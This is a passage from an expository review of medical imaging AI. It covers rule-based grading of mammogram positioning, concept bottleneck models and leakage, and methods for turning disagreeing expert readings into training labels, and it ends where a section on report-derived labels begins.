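Sonio's criteria need only yes/no answers from the network, but some mammography criteria depend on lengths and angles. If the radiographer positions the breast badly, some tissue, and any cancer in it, falls outside the image. A standard examination includes two views of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal) and one at an angle (mediolateral oblique). In the oblique view, a common check uses the *posterior nipple line*, which runs back from the nipple and meets the edge of the chest muscle at a right angle. If the line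 reaches the edge of the image before reaching the muscle, some deep tissue is probably missing.

Denizoglu, Tanyel and colleagues (2026), in *Landmark Regression with Attention U-Net for Assessing Breast Positioning Quality*, turned this check into code. Their network marks the nipple N and the two ends, A and B, of the visible edge of the muscle. The code then finds where the nipple line meets that edge. Written with vectors, the calculation is

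t = (N − A) · (B − A) / |B − A|²

where t is 0 at A and 1 at B. If t is between 0 and 1, the line reaches the visible muscle and the image is "good". Otherwise it is "poor".

The same study compared its landmark system with a network that classified each image as good or poor in one step, using 2,000 oblique images from two Vietnamese hospitals. The reference standard was the result of applying the geometric rule to landmarks that a radiologist had marked by hand. The landmark system was right for 85.5% of the images and the one-step network for 73.7%. The difference was greatest for poorly positioned images. The landmark system caught 80.2% of them and the one-step network 48.2%.

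That reference standard favours the landmark system, because both use the same rule. Another radiologist judged the images as a whole, and against her grades the gap shrank to 82.2% versus 78.0%. A plainer landmark detector, without the components that help the network focus on relevant parts of the image, reached only 71.8% against the geometric reference. This was no better than direct scoring, so splitting the task into measurement and rule did not produce the gain by itself. All the results come from cross-validation within one dataset, with no external validation.

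The written rule was also stricter than the expert. It classified 747 images as poor when applied to the hand-marked landmarks, while she classified 537 as poor. Denizoglu and colleagues note that experienced radiologists may accept an image in which the line misses the muscle by a few millimetres. The network placed the lower end of the muscle an average of 8.1 mm from the radiologist's mark, so this error alone could change the classification of borderline images.

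### Why accurate measurements did not give matching grades

A full assessment of positioning involves many more criteria. The PGMI system, which began in the British screening programme, grades each mammogram as perfect, good, moderate or inadequate. It covers the nipple, the muscle, the fold beneath the breast, the amount of glandular tissue in the image and skin folds, among other things. If a mammogram is graded inadequate, the woman may have to return for another.

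In *AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography*, Santner, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prototype from the French company Hera-MI could reproduce these grades. They collected 200 examinations (800 images) from 13 hospitals and clinics in Austria and Switzerland. Three radiographers, each with more than ten years' experience of PGMI, graded every image independently. All three agreed on only 246 images (31%). Where two agreed, their grade usually became the reference standard, and a radiographer and a radiologist settled 30 further cases.

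The developers had trained the network on 12,000 other images to outline the muscle, nipple, glandular tissue and fold, and to judge some points directly, such as whether the nipple was correctly positioned. Code calculated the angles and lengths from the outlines. A rule layer then converted the results to a score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 was inadequate, 3 to 5 moderate, 6 to 9 good, and 10 perfect. In the manufacturer's own validation, the average error was below 2 degrees for the muscle angle and below 2 mm for the nipple line.

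Despite those small errors, agreement on the grades was modest. Santner and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of two grades counts four times as much as a difference of one. The tables give an overall kappa of 0.41 for the view from above and 0.38 for the oblique view. (The abstract gives 0.14 and 0.25 instead. The paper's counts of images in each combination of grades reproduce the figures in the tables, so the abstract appears to be wrong.)

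The team had also separated out 280 "challenging" images, for example those with an indistinct nipple or a muscle too short to allow the usual measurement. Kappas for the oblique view show where the software had trouble:

| Oblique view | Ordinary images | Challenging images |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle angle | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Fold beneath the breast | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nipple in profile | 0.63 | 0.00 |
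| Comparison of nipple lines | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Muscle shape and length | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Overall grade | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Agreement remained good for the muscle angle but fell from substantial to none for the nipple. Of the 139 challenging oblique images with a usable reference grade, the software graded 122 "moderate" overall, so it hardly distinguished between them.

Part of the explanation is that the manufacturer's average errors did not come from these 800 images, and an average can hide occasional large mistakes. A radiographer reviewed 75 challenging images on which the software and the readers differed by at least two grades or disagreed about whether the image was "inadequate". The software had misidentified the muscle in 17 of them. In 19 the nipple line measurement was wrong or hard to follow, and in 19 it was doubtful whether the software had found the nipple. A length measured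 from the wrong starting point is useless, even if the measurement itself is accurate. Because the software compares the nipple lines in the two views, locating the nipple wrongly in one can spoil the assessment of both images.

The rule layer caused further problems. It gave each image the grade of its worst criterion, whereas the readers weighed the criteria against one another. The software still graded fewer images inadequate than the readers did, although its rule might be expected to make it harsher. In the view from above, it never graded any criterion inadequate, so it graded no image inadequate, while the readers graded 47 that way. In the oblique view, the muscle angle was the only criterion it ever graded inadequate, so that criterion must account for all 26 of its inadequate grades. Only 13 of these matched the readers' 60. Across both views, the software found 13 of the 107 images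 that the readers graded inadequate.

Some criteria were missing or had little effect. The prototype could not detect skin folds or blur. It rated the inner part of the glandular tissue perfect in all 400 images taken from above, although the readers did so in only 149. The readers also counted a nipple at the edge of the skin as moderate and one hidden within the tissue as inadequate, but the software did not distinguish between them.

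Even a small measurement error can turn a pass into a fail when the true value is close to the cutoff. For example, if the minimum angle is 15 degrees and the true angle is 16, an error of 2 degrees can produce a failing measurement of 14. Since experienced readers were unanimous on fewer than a third of the images, no software could have closely matched all the readers.

These problems need different remedies. A programmer could allow more criteria to produce an inadequate grade, or replace the worst-criterion rule with a weighted one, without retraining anything. Detecting an indistinct nipple requires a better network. The readers' habit of weighing the criteria is harder to reproduce, because PGMI does not specify any weights.

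### Two tools that apply the same standard differently

Different companies can also turn the same written standard into different code. Gennaro, Trazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of two automated PGMI-based software tools for breast positioning quality assessment*, published in October 2026, ran two commercial products on 3,112 images from 778 Italian women, most of them about 45 years old. Some of the products' rules differ substantially:

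| Criterion | Volpara Lab | b-box plus |
|---|---|---|
| Nipple direction, from above | less than 5° off centre | within 25° of the breast's midline |
| Nipple line, from above | no more than 1 cm shorter than in the oblique view | muscle visible, and a 20 mm limit relative to the oblique view |
| Muscle angle, oblique | 10° to 20°, with further rules on length and shape | more than 15° |
| Skin folds, from above | not assessed | large, small or absent |

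A muscle at 12 degrees would meet Volpara's angle rule but fail the one in b-box plus, while a muscle at 25 degrees would do the opposite, so the two products could disagree even if both measured the angle perfectly.

Volpara and b-box plus gave the same grade to 48.2% of the images. Given how often each assigned each grade, they would agree on about 35% by chance. The weighted kappa was 0.044, barely above chance, because their grades differed by two or more levels on about one image in eight. Volpara rated 0.7% of the images inadequate, and b-box plus rated 10.9% inadequate. A clinic that switched from Volpara to b-box plus could see its apparent failure rate rise fifteenfold without any change in its radiographers' work.

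The rules are probably not the whole explanation, because the products analysed different data from the same scan. Volpara used the raw X-ray projections, while b-box plus used a processed two-dimensional image. The study also had no expert grades, so it cannot show which product was more accurate. The gap was widest for the densest breasts, where b-box plus rated 21.0% of images inadequate and Volpara rated 0.6% inadequate.

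Even a correct measurement does not show whether the radiographer could have positioned the woman better. Karić, Šegota Ritoša and Valković Zujić (2026), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Pectoral Muscle Visualisation as an Indicator of Positioning Quality*, measured the pectoral muscle by hand in 464 oblique images from one Croatian hospital. They found that its average width ranged from 35.0 mm for one radiographer to 54.2 mm for another, which suggests that technique affects the width, but they note that the woman's anatomy does too.

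A rule layer may be useful even when its grades only roughly match an expert's. In *Enhancing breast positioning quality through real-time AI feedback*, Sexauer, Riehle and colleagues (2025) studied a Swiss hospital that introduced an earlier version of b-box, which gives radiographers feedback within seconds. A radiologist who did not know when each image was taken graded 13.3% of images as inadequate before the introduction, 5.4% soon afterwards and 3.2% two years later. Her agreement with the software was only fair, with a kappa of 0.33 in the 2021 images.

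The software's default rules can be loose approximations of the written criteria. One PGMI criterion is whether the image includes all the glandular tissue. In the view from above, b-box treated this as met if the chest muscle was visible or the nipple line was long enough. This is a reasonable proxy, and apparently good enough to prompt better positioning. But the study compared periods before and after the software was introduced, with no control group, and the staff changed over the two years. Some of the co-authors work for the manufacturer.

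### From acceptable images to diagnoses

The same two steps can be used to apply a rule for interpreting the image. Sonio's other product, Sonio Suspect, identifies the view, finds the structures and then checks for eight possible abnormalities based on which structures are missing, misplaced or the wrong size. If the cavum septum pellucidum isn't seen, Sonio Detect counts this against the image, while Sonio Suspect reports a suspected abnormality in the fetus, although a badly angled slice could also hide the structure. Sonio Suspect always answers "suspected" or "not suspected" for this finding. It can return "can't be analyzed" only for two findings about organs on the wrong side of the body.

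In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 American physicians to read 750 images with and without the software. A third of the images showed one of the eight abnormalities. With the software, the physicians' average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. These gains are large, but the study used single still images, and some of its authors are Sonio employees.

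The physicians often accepted the software's wrong findings, even though a named finding should be easy to check. They followed the software in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of the cases where it raised a false alarm. A doctor can verify that a structure is missing only if she can find it herself, and without the software these physicians had missed nearly half of the abnormalities.

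Radiologists assess thyroid nodules, lumps in the gland at the front of the neck, with a rule that is almost a computer program. ACR TI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology published in 2017, assigns points for a nodule's composition, brightness, shape, margin and bright spots on ultrasound. A nodule gets 2 points for being solid, 2 for being dark and 3 for being taller than it is wide. The total determines the risk category, and the category determines the size at which the guideline recommends a biopsy.

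A solid, dark, smooth nodule that is wider than tall and has no bright spots scores 4 points, so the rule recommends a biopsy if it measures at least 1.5 cm. If a network mistakes its shape for taller than wide, the score rises to 7, which puts the nodule in the highest category and lowers the biopsy threshold to 1 cm. For a 1.2 cm nodule, that one error changes the recommendation from no biopsy to biopsy. A doctor who sees the list of points can spot the mistake, but could not if the network gave only a probability of cancer.

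The points can also come from data. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Revise ACR TI-RADS Risk Stratification of Thyroid Nodules*, Wildman-Tobriner, Buda and colleagues (2019) kept the radiologists' features but used an algorithm to search for better points, based on 1,325 nodules with known biopsy results. The resulting system, AI TI-RADS, changed the points for eight features. On 100 further nodules read by an expert, its specificity was 65%, compared with 47% for the original. Only 15 of those nodules were cancers, so the test gives much stronger evidence about avoiding unnecessary biopsies than about missing cancers. The rule is still short enough for a doctor to apply by hand, although experts no longer choose every number in it.

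### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* learns both stages. One part of the network predicts features that experts have named, called concepts, and another part, the label predictor, turns those features into a diagnosis. The training data need two kinds of label for each image, one for the features and one for the diagnosis. Developers can train the two parts separately or together. When they train them together, they reduce a weighted sum:

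total loss = diagnosis loss + λ × feature loss

A large λ puts more weight on predicting the named features correctly. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), the main attraction is that a radiologist can correct those features. If the radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, for example, the label predictor recalculates the diagnosis.

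This works as intended only if each feature score measures just the feature it is named after. *Leakage* occurs when a score also carries other information. Suppose a thyroid model has a feature called "solid" but none for blood flow, which helps to predict cancer. Two solid nodules might score 0.81 and 0.97 for "solid". Both scores are close to the correct answer of 1, and their feature losses differ by only 0.18. If training pushes the score above 0.9 whenever blood flow looks suspicious, the label predictor can use the exact score to estimate blood flow. The screen shows "solid" for both nodules, so the doctor cannot see that the diagnosis partly depends on blood flow.

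Espinosa Zarlenga expresses this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage about the diagnosis Y is present when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true feature and Ĉ is the model's version of it. In other words, the model's "solid" score tells the label predictor more about cancer than the fact of being solid does. Scores can also leak information about other named features. Training both parts together encourages leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work that found it even when the named features were statistically unrelated to one another.

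One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the label predictor receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls models that do this "hard". Both nodules would score 1 after rounding, which would remove the blood-flow signal and its contribution to the diagnosis. TI-RADS and other fixed rule layers have the same limitation, since they use only the features the experts listed.

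Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because experts rarely name every feature that matters. In a test on bird photographs, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy as the list of features became shorter. A model can instead give the unnamed information a separate channel alongside the named features. To keep corrections useful, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes an extra loss that measures the error in the diagnosis after all the named features are corrected. A doctor still cannot see everything behind the diagnosis, but correcting the features should improve it.

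In practice, though, a busy doctor may correct one or two features and leave the rest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that even an accurate correction can make the diagnosis worse. Suppose a model calculates a risk score as 2 × "dark" plus a number from the separate channel. For one unusual type of nodule, it wrongly sets "dark" to 0 instead of 1, but the separate channel has learned to compensate by adding 2, so the total is 2, which is correct. If a doctor then changes "dark" to 1, the separate channel still adds 2, and the total rises to 4.

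Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes as close as one likes to meeting the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for harmless leakage. In their experiments, the extra loss for fully corrected features reduced the harm once all the features had been corrected, but did not reliably prevent it when only some had been. They therefore add another loss, which penalises the model whenever a step in a series of corrections increases the diagnostic error. Together, the two losses substantially reduced how often corrections did harm and how much harm they did, with little reduction in the accuracy of the features or the diagnosis.

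## Turning a reading scale into labels when experts disagree

Experts who apply the same rule often give different answers, as the radiographers in Santner and colleagues' mammogram study did. Doctors who grade retinal photographs or biopsy slides also disagree. Developers have to turn these answers into one label for each training image, and their method affects both what the model learns and how accurate it appears in tests.

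### One photograph, three readers

Suppose three doctors check the same photograph for a disease that 20% of such patients have. The first, a specialist with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, says yes. The other two, each with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, say no.

| Method | Label | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | no (0) | how close the vote was, and who voted which way |
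| Soft label (share of readers who said yes) | 0.33 | who said yes |
| Bayes' rule, using each reader's reliability | 0.47 | what each reader saw |
| Adjudication (discussion until all agree) | yes or no | the original disagreement |

Majority voting is easy to apply and explain, but a 2–1 vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Split votes can decide many of a dataset's labels. *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* describes a model that judges from patients' own photographs whether their bowel is clean enough for a procedure. A surgical resident, a faculty surgeon and a medical graduate student labelled 1,018 images, each casting one vote per image. They all agreed on 47.2% of the images, and a 2–1 vote decided another 52.7%.

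A soft label records how close the vote was, but a vote of three gives only a rough estimate of how divided experts are. If 60% of all experts would say yes to an image, there is a 35% chance that at most one of three randomly chosen experts will.

In adjudication, a specialist can point out a haemorrhage that the others overlooked. But discussion is slow, and a confident reader may persuade the others of something false. Some teams therefore hold discussions only as a last resort. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) describes a set of prostate biopsies for which a meeting was held only on the cases still in dispute after two rounds of grading.

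Bayes' rule gives the specialist more weight because her answer is stronger evidence. Her "yes" is 18 times as likely if the disease is present (0.90) as if it is absent (0.05). A "no" from one of the others has a probability of 0.40 if the disease is present and 0.90 if it is absent, so it multiplies the odds by only 0.44. The starting odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and so

odds = 0.25 × 18 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.89

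probability = 0.89 / (1 + 0.89) ≈ 47%

This still rounds to "no", but it's close to 50%, whereas the majority label trains the network as if the disease were certainly absent.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent, meaning that once we know whether the disease is present, knowing one reader's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose the two weaker readers trained together and always give the same answer. The second "no" then adds no information, so the odds are 0.25 × 18 × 0.44, or 2, and the probability is 67%. Shared mistakes can also make the calculated probability too high. If both of these readers mistake the same speck of dust for a lesion, the formula counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence of disease.

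### Estimating each reader's reliability

In practice nobody hands the developers each reader's sensitivity and specificity. Measuring them seems to require the true answers, which are exactly what is missing. Dawid and Skene proposed a way round this in 1979, which *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes as the foundation of later work on annotator reliability. It alternates between two estimates:

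1. Start with a rough probability of disease for each image, such as the share of readers who said yes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each reader's sensitivity and specificity. An image with a probability of 0.47 counts as 0.47 of a diseased image and 0.53 of a healthy one.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these figures to recalculate the probability for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

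When a scale has more than two levels, a table of probabilities replaces the two figures for each reader. The table shows, for instance, how often she calls a moderate case severe.

The method gives more weight to readers whose answers fit the overall pattern, so it is vulnerable to shared mistakes. If the two weaker readers both habitually overlook small haemorrhages, they will keep outvoting the specialist, and the calculation may rate her as prone to false alarms. Her correct answers would then count for less than they would in a simple vote.

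Developers can use a small set of adjudicated images to learn which expert to believe when experts disagree. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) describes a small network that receives two annotators' labels for an X-ray and learns to predict the label chosen after someone resolved their disagreements. Majority voting helps little with only two annotators, because every disagreement is a tie. The team then applied the network to a larger collection that had no adjudicated labels.

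STAPLE (2004) applies the same idea to outlines. It treats each pixel as a yes/no question (is this part of the tumour?) and estimates each expert's sensitivity and specificity over all the pixels while working out the most probable outline. It became the standard method for merging contours, but Renjie He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, argues that it usually gains nothing over a majority vote. The tests used synthetic images and simulated readers, so the true outline was known. With seven or more readers, STAPLE's outline was almost identical to the one produced by keeping every pixel marked by more than a fixed share of readers. That share could be as low as about 32%, so the outline tended to be larger than a majority vote would give.

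The trouble comes mainly from the background. Every reader agrees that the far corner of a scan isn't tumour, and thousands of such easy pixels make everyone's specificity look almost perfect. If a reader's sensitivity is 0.8 and her estimated specificity is 0.999, one "yes" from her multiplies the odds by 800 and can easily outweigh several colleagues who said no. Small structures suffer most. He measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so that 1 means a perfect match:

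| Share of the image that the structure covers | STAPLE | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.281 | 0.841 |
| 0.5% | 0.046 | 0.556 |

STAPLE's result also depended on its starting guess, and 95% of random starts led to an inferior solution. Simulated readers are simpler than real ones, but Van Leemput and Sabuncu had found a similar problem on brain scans in 2014, where STAPLE missed the best solution in 55% of cases with five readers. The paper recommends majority voting for panels of up to ten.

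### Retinopathy grading moves from votes to discussion

The Google retinopathy system of 2016 relied on majority votes. Gulshan and colleagues had 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade each of 128,175 photographs three to seven times. Panels of eight and seven ophthalmologists graded two further collections for testing. Referable disease meant moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling at the macula. The system's AUC for detecting it, measured against the panels' majority votes, was 0.991 on one collection and 0.990 on the other.

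These results are excellent, but the ophthalmologists whose votes set the labels often disagreed. In the larger test collection, all eight agreed on 85.6% of the photographs without referable disease but on only 19.6% of those with it. Gulshan and colleagues warn that the system may do less well on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would miss. The test could not have revealed this, because most of the ophthalmologists would have voted to label such a photograph healthy.

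They also tested where additional grades were most useful. More grades per training image brought no improvement. But when they kept the trained network fixed and reduced the validation set from an average of 4.5 grades per image to one, its measured specificity at 97% sensitivity fell by 36% relative to the value with all the grades. The whole drop came from the less reliable reference grades.

In training, other readers' correct grades on similar photographs tend to cancel out one reader's slip on a single photograph, but adding more photographs doesn't cancel out a mistake that most readers make.

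Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, looked for such mistakes. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 new photographs, then discussed every one they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Against that consensus, each specialist had originally found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. By majority vote, they had found 88.1%, missing 25 of the 210 cases. In 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no retinopathy.

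If the specialists' misses had been independent, their majority vote should have missed about 13% of cases, close to the actual 11.9%. This is encouraging for methods that assume independence, but the study could not detect the most serious kind of shared error, a lesion that all three specialists overlooked. They did not discuss photographs on which they had all agreed, so a photograph with such a lesion stayed labeled "healthy" in the reference standard.

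A panel of three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and a specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these, and confusion between real lesions and artefacts, such as dust on the lens, for another 20%. In 16%, the disagreement was over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide between "mild" and "moderate". Some disputes came from the scale. For example, the specialists were unsure whether many haemorrhages in a photograph centred on the macula meant moderate or severe disease, and they had to agree on more precise definitions. They said afterwards that they had been more exacting than in everyday practice, so a model tested against their labels has to meet a standard that patients don't usually get from a single doctor.

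Krause and colleagues did not adjudicate the training set, which had more than 1.6 million photographs. They used adjudicated labels only for the final test and for a validation set of 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training images. The choice of reference standard changed how good the same models looked at detecting moderate or worse disease:

| Model | AUC against the specialists' majority vote | AUC against their consensus |
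|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| The same with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 can't all be credited to adjudication, because the new model also had sharper input images, a newer network design and far more training data, and no experiment isolated the effect of the adjudicated validation set. There is better evidence that adjudication helps developers make good design choices. In the 2016 model's input, a microaneurysm could occupy a single pixel or less. When the team increased the resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 when measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A team with only the majority labels might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

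Google has since made adjudication part of how it checks the system in use. For the Indian study of 2025, Brant and colleagues had three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, grade and adjudicate each photograph. They left out photographs on which the three could not agree. This is understandable, since those photographs had no agreed answer to score against, but it removed some of the hardest cases, so the reported sensitivity may be slightly too high. The remaining errors did little harm. The software graded four severe or proliferative cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

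### Prostate grading and the PANDA challenge

To check for prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. In the Gleason system, the pathologist identifies growth patterns from 3 (still fairly gland-like) to 5 (hardly gland-like at all) and combines two of them into a score. The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) groups the scores into grades 1 to 5. A score of 3+4, where pattern 3 is more common, is grade 2, while 4+3 is grade 3. When a core has nearly equal amounts of patterns 3 and 4, a small difference in judgement can change its grade.

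*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* puts kappa between pathologists at 0.30 to 0.70. Agreement also depends on which pathologists are compared. In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, four pathologists graded 425 biopsies. Weighted kappa was 0.89 between the two specialists in urological pathology and 0.69 between the two generalists, but only 0.50 to 0.59 between a specialist and a generalist. A model that perfectly copied one of the generalists would therefore score no higher than 0.59 against either specialist.

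Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, report on the PANDA challenge, a competition in which 1,010 teams built grading models from 10,616 biopsies. The Dutch training labels came from routine pathology reports, and a single specialist supplied the Swedish ones. But panels of specialists set the reference standard for most of the testing. For the American biopsies, two specialists graded each case and a third reviewed any disagreement.

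Several leading teams tried to clean the training labels automatically. They looked for biopsies whose label was far from the model's prediction, removed or relabelled them, retrained the model and repeated the process. This gets rid of many labelling errors, but it can also flag correct labels on rare kinds of cancer, because the model had few examples of them to learn from. Cleaning could therefore remove examples the model needs for unusual patients.

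Fifteen selected models had an average weighted kappa of 0.931 on new biopsies from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but 0.862 on outside biopsies from the United States and 0.868 on those from Europe. The models still found nearly all the cancers, but they called more healthy tissue cancerous. For a representative model, specificity fell from 92.9% to 75.2% on the American biopsies. Bulten and colleagues suspect differences in the data and thresholds chosen using only European biopsies. Different grading habits are probably not the cause, because weighted kappa was about 0.94 when the American and European panels graded each other's cases.

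More recent external tests have gone well. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) took three models trained on Swedish and Norwegian slides and tested them on 339 slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. The models agreed with the pathologists about as closely as the pathologists agreed with one another, with average weighted kappas of 0.801 and 0.799 respectively.

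They also asked a third pathologist to review nine slides on which at least two models had made a large error, such as calling a grade 2 cancer benign. The new reading resolved four of the five such errors by the model built specifically for prostate cancer, so some of these errors may have been mistakes in the reference standard. But the team did not request a new reading of slides on which the models and the first two pathologists agreed, where it could only have lowered the models' measured accuracy.

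### Training on the disagreement

Soft labels need no new loss function, because cross-entropy also works when the label is 0.33. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* cites a large comparison in which two simple methods beat more complicated ones. One used the share of votes as the label, and the other treated each reader's answer as a separate training example. With cross-entropy and the same number of readers for each image, the two methods give the same average loss.

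Whether this is a good idea depends on why the readers disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, for truly ambiguous data, the spread of answers *is* the ground truth, and that reducing it to one answer gives the model a false target. That is persuasive for an image on the border between two grades, but much less so for a microaneurysm that two of three doctors missed, since a label of 0.33 then trains the network to assign a low probability to a plainly visible lesion.

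Disagreement can also come from the wording of the label. *CheXthought* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax (air around a lung) on chest X-rays, but 0.23 for "Pleural Other". This category covers several kinds of thickening and scarring of the lung lining, and readers tended to name the specific kind without ticking the general box. A soft label for "Pleural Other" would therefore partly record how readers fill in the form.

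Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, used soft labels on 1,015 images of prostate tissue. Three pathologists marked the growth features in each image, and each pixel's label was the distribution of their answers. The model's Dice score was 0.713, against 0.691 for a model that outlined the Gleason patterns directly. That comparison tests whether predicting named features first helps, not whether soft labels work better than majority labels. The team also compared the two kinds of label, but on held-out images, which is a weaker test than testing on patients from new hospitals.

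The best-known evidence that soft labels help with unfamiliar images comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with about 51 annotators per image. Few medical datasets could get that many. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) adds that such studies did not systematically compare soft labels with *label smoothing*, which changes every 1 to about 0.9 whether or not anyone disagreed. Smoothing also makes a network less overconfident, and it requires no extra annotation. Soft labels are a sensible choice where developers already have several readings per image, but there is little evidence so far that they improve results on outside patients.

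Disagreement can also be useful in testing. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) proposes scoring models against the probabilities instead of the majority answer, so that a model is penalized less for missing a finding that half the experts also missed. This requires datasets that include each reader's answers, and few public medical datasets do.

### The ceiling on agreement with a panel

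If an expert panel mislabels 5 of 100 test images, a perfect model scored against the panel's labels would get 95%, while a model that reproduced the panel's mistakes would get 100%. Such a test can measure a model's agreement with the experts, but it cannot show that the model is better than they are, and among high-scoring models it may rank a worse one first.

The ceiling depends on which images are in the test. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, tested a grading model on 10,366 biopsy cores from 1,028 Swedish patients, and found a weighted kappa of 0.86 against one pathologist. Several pathologists had graded some of the cores:

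| Cores | Pathologists against one another | Model against the pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| 347 chosen at random | 0.90–0.94 | 0.90 |
| 548 cancerous cores on which two pathologists had disagreed | 0.57–0.67 | 0.62 |

A kappa of 0.62 would look poor by itself, but on those cores the pathologists did no better. Easy cases can make a kappa look better. When Ji and colleagues left out the benign cores, the overall figure fell from 0.86 to about 0.7. A kappa therefore means little unless it is compared with how well the experts agreed with one another on the same images.

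Even one reader's answers are less stable than an average suggests. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares 5,188 pairs of judgements that readers made on the same items under two reading conditions. In 19.6% of the pairs, the reader agreed with the AI under one condition and disagreed under the other. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so overall agreement with the AI was almost identical, at 54.7% under both conditions.

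### Labels from outcomes

Developers can avoid the ceiling by using a label that doesn't come from somebody reading the same image, such as a biopsy result for a mammogram, a cancer diagnosis within the next few years, or the pain that patients report in an X-rayed knee. A model can then prove right where the experts were wrong. The American part of the PANDA test came close to using such a label, because the panel could also use chemical stains that help identify tumours. On a subset of those biopsies, the models missed 1.9% of cancers on average and general pathologists missed 7.3%, though the representative model also raised many more false alarms than the representative pathologist.

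Outcome labels have a different weakness, because doctors do not biopsy everyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it. If all 135 flagged patients have a biopsy but only a random fifth of the others do, the biopsies of unflagged patients would include 2 of the 10 missed cases and 171 of the 855 healthy people.

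| | All 1,000 patients | Biopsied patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90/100 = 90% | 90/92 = 98% |
| Specificity | 855/900 = 95% | 171/216 = 79% |

This distortion is called *verification bias*. Here it is easy to correct by counting each biopsied patient five times if the software had not flagged them. But doctors in real clinics don't choose whom to biopsy at random. They choose patients because of a blood test, a family history or something odd in the image, and the correction works only if the records include those reasons.

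The same bias can arise when experts check only some of the labels. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares Google's system with the regular graders of Thailand's national screening programme. If the software and the grader gave a photograph the same severity grade and no specialist had adjudicated it, that grade counted as correct. If both had missed disease in such a photograph, their answer of "no disease" would have counted as correct.

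Selection also affects training. The revised thyroid points described earlier came from nodules with biopsy results, so nodules that looked too harmless to biopsy did not influence the points. If a few of those nodules were unusual-looking cancers, they would have been missing from both the training and test data.

Labels based on later events don't require a biopsy of every patient, but they take years to collect, and treatment can change the outcome. A man whose aggressive tumour was removed in time may be recorded as having a good outcome, which would teach a model that the tumour was harmless. Ji and colleagues compared their model's grades with deaths from prostate cancer in 965 men. Men it graded 4+3 had about twice the risk of those it graded 3+4, and the risk was higher still at the highest grades. The grades evidently reflect something about the disease and not just one pathologist's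 habits.

But Ji and colleagues had no comparable patient-level grades from pathologists, so they could not say whether the model predicted death better than a doctor would. All the men already had a cancer diagnosis, and about half had died of the disease because the original studies deliberately paired men who died of it with men who did not. The model classified the biopsies of 58 men as benign, and 18 of those men died of prostate cancer. This kind of error is serious, but a sample of diagnosed patients cannot show how often it would happen among all men who have a biopsy.

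## Taking labels and rewards from written reports

Expert panels and biopsies are too expensive for labeling hundreds of thousands of images, but hospitals already have a cheaper source of labels in their radiology reports. Radiologists write a report for each X-ray or scan they read, and the hospital stores it with the image. If a program can turn these reports into labels, developers get a large training set without experts having to review the images again.

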